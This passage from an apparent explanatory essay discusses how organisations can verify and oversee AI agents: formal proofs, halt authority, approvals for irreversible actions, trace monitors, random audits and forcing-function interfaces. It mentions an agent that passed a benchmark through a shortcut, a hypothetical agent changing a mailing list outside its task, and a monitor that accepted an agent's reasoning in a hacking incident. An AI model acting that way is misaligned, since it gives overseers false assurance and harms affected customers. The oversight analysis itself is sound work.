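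Anthropic's proofs apply to programs that do one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of Linux and the RISC-V processor design. They don't show that the libraries have no other bugs. Most ordinary servers and many laptops use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86. The security company Zellic believes this is the first proof of its kind.

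People must also judge whether the proof is about the right property. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* examines lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in the language Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A compression program should have this property, but a program that left the data unchanged would have it too, so the theorem alone doesn't show that lean-zip makes files smaller.

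A Claude agent looked for remaining bugs by testing the program with about 106 million inputs, and found that a small malformed archive could crash it. The crash came from the archive-reading code, which nobody had proved anything about.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that, as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a verification company, so they have an interest in this view, but lean-zip supports it. Keles recommends dropping the phrase "formally verified software" and naming the proved properties instead.

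For the customer database, the company could prove that the merging program never loses a contract. That proof would be useful and would hold for every possible database. But the program could still merge a married couple's records. Whether two records describe the same person depends on facts outside the database, so no proof about the program alone can establish it.

### A person who can stop the work

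The IT employee who allowed 46 actions wasn't responsible for customer data and probably didn't know how many couples share an email address. The company now gives the job to the customer-data manager, and a deputy covers absences. The manager has half a day a week for it, and can pause the agent, withdraw its password and restore the original records.

Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, inspect its trace, demand a rerun or contest its output before anyone relies on it. They also think agent developers focus too much on letting people intervene and too little on helping them understand what is happening, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

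Their fieldwork shows how much verification depends on knowing the subject. In one task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. Ryo, the lead researcher, checked the analysis by looking at a plot of the left and right front legs. These should alternate when a fly walks, so if they didn't, he would know something had already gone wrong. Someone without his training might have seen only wavy lines in the plot. Ryo also checked the speed threshold that separated the two labels, and whether the labels fell within periods when the fly was walking.

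Even Ryo's plot could miss an error. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot looks plausible. A test on a few frames with known labels would probably catch this more reliably than watching the plot more carefully.

Expertise also gives only partial protection against a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% in the least experienced group and from 82% to 46% in the most experienced group.

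The evidence for naming one responsible person is mostly indirect. Putting one agent in charge of safety helped teams of AI agents catch more sepsis cases, but it may not work the same way with people. The drawback is clearer, because people who understand the data well enough to do this job usually have other work. A company that adds oversight to their full schedules has mostly decided who will be blamed if something goes wrong, without giving that person time to prevent it.

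### Fewer, larger decisions

People who face a stream of approval prompts have little time for each one, so the company replaces the 46 prompts with two decisions. The manager decides whether to accept the plan, including the rule for matching records, and then whether to replace the live database with the merged copy. The agent can do everything in between without asking, because mistakes on a copy are easy to undo.

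Requiring approval only for irreversible actions can give an overseer much more time to review each request. The overseer of 20 agents described earlier received 600 requests an hour and had six seconds for each. In Anthropic's data on tool calls, 0.8% of actions were irreversible. At that rate, the overseer would get about five requests an hour and could spend 12 minutes on each.

More time doesn't guarantee better decisions. In Yan's experiment, people who saw only the ten riskiest actions blocked no more overreach than people who had to approve all 18. *Plan-Then-Execute* also found that people are poor at spotting flawed plans. Showing them different evidence when they decide probably helps. The manager's second prompt should show the results of the database checks and a few merged pairs instead of the name of a script.

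Someone also has to correctly identify which actions are irreversible. Making them reversible is better where possible. If the company keeps the original records for 90 days, the manager can undo a bad merge even after approving it.

### Software that reads every trace

The database checks examine only the parts of the result that someone thought to check. Suppose that during its second attempt, the agent runs into an error involving the company's mailing list, rebuilds the list, and accidentally opts 900 people back in. The manager had written a requirement about this, but none of the queries checked it.

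An automated monitor that reads the agent's whole trace could detect that the agent had changed a table outside its task and alert the manager, who could then stop the work and restore the list. Software can do this for every session, including those a person would find too long or dull to read. In Anthropic's approval experiment, a classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than human testers did.

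To learn what the monitor misses, the company should plant faults in copies of past traces and report how many the monitor catches. It also needs to give someone the power to act on alerts and a deadline for handling them. In the OpenAI incident described earlier, the agent's run continued for hours after a person began reviewing it.

Software that is good at finding problems can quickly produce more alerts than people are available to check. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that by 22 May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and found that 91% were real. The other 21,119 had received no review outside Anthropic, and only 97 fixes had reached the projects.

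### Audits of work that passed

If people look only at work that fails a check or triggers an alert, they won't learn what the checks and the monitor miss. Random audits address this by including work that appears fine.

Passi and Singh describe an agent that had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly to stand in for all of them. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the benchmark's tolerance and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. Ryo called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". On another set of flies, the same shortcut could easily have given a wrong answer.

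Reconstructing an agent's work can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a geography question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading those messages at an ordinary pace would take about half an hour. A company that reviewed every small task this way might lose the benefit of using agents.

An auditor can check the database merges without reading the log by comparing a random sample of merged pairs with the customers' signed contracts, which neither the agent nor the queries used. At three minutes a pair, checking all 2,012 merges would take about 100 hours.

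| Pairs audited | Time | Chance of including at least one of the 12 wrong merges |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 hours | 46% |
| 300 | 15 hours | 86% |

An auditor who finds one wrongly merged pair of records could use it to find the rest. If the records belong to a father and son who share a name, and the son's has no birth date, the auditor can ask for every merged pair with a missing date. Random audits are less useful for errors that have nothing in common, and they will usually miss a single catastrophic error. A company should therefore check the highest-stakes work every time and use random audits for the rest.

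### Judging before seeing the answer

The radiologists might have done better if they had rated each mammogram before they saw the suggestion. Some interfaces require users to make their own judgment first. For the database, a tool could show the manager two records, ask whether they belong to the same person, and only then reveal whether the agent merged them. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt people's tendency to accept an answer without thinking.

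*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) found that cognitive forcing functions, which are interface designs that make people think, reduced overreliance on AI significantly more than simply explaining the AI's recommendations. But people tended to perform better with the systems they liked and trusted less. The designs also helped mainly people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them least.

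Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing interventions did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. In medicine, *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* reports that a forcing strategy seemed to improve people's reasoning in think-aloud interviews, but a randomised trial did not confirm the benefit. Participants' low engagement with the tool may explain this, though an overseer in a hurry might not engage with it either.

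*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that is closer to overseeing an agent. In it, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

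People who identified assumptions gave the most accurate feedback. Their feedback was significantly more accurate than that of people who answered the "what if" question, but not than that of people who clicked "Proceed". Participants nevertheless thought the "what if" question was more helpful.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to show the opposite. Identifying assumptions roughly halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with clicking "Proceed". This could be a reporting error, because the adjusted analysis also reverses which tasks people found difficult, yet the paper describes the adjusted ranking of the groups as consistent with the original one. If the paper has swapped accurate and inaccurate answers, the adjusted analysis would favour the assumptions prompt. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence that such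 prompts help.

These interfaces also slow people down every time they are used, so they make the most sense for a few important decisions. The manager could judge ten pairs of records before approving the merge, but not all 2,012.

### Who checks the checker?

Automated checks could replace one source of false assurance with another. A dashboard that once showed that the company recorded 95% of its agents' errors might now show that a monitor reads 100% of their traces. A manager could easily mistake either figure for the share of errors that the company catches.

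This objection is strongest when different checks miss the same errors, because a second check then adds little. There is some evidence that this happens. In Anthropic's approval experiment, the testers were worse at catching the dangerous commands that the classifier missed than the ones it blocked. A checker can also repeat the agent's mistake by accepting its explanation, as one of Anthropic's monitors did when it read Mythos 5's reasoning in the hacking incident.

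A check can miss an agent's error even when someone else writes it. A person wrote the database query without seeing the agent's script, but both mishandled missing birth dates because they followed a requirement that didn't mention them. A second query based on the same requirement might well have failed too. The signed contracts were more useful because they contained information that the database lacked.

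A company can measure how well a checker works, so the objection doesn't lead to an endless series of checkers. It can run a monitor on 1,000 planted faults overnight. If the monitor catches 900, its detection rate for faults of that kind is probably between 88% and 92%. The company can repeat the test whenever it updates the monitor. Measuring a person this precisely would take months, and the person might recognise the test. But if the people who plant the faults have also forgotten about missing birth dates, the score won't show whether the monitor catches those, which is another reason to keep auditing real work at random.

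Even proof checkers depend on things that someone has to trust. The search for bugs in lean-zip also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that Lean programs need to run. The error affected every version of Lean released up to that point. The proofs about lean-zip were still valid, but they depended on the assumption that the runtime worked. Fuzz testing exposed the error because it ran the whole program without relying on that assumption. It found no memory errors in the agents' Lean code.
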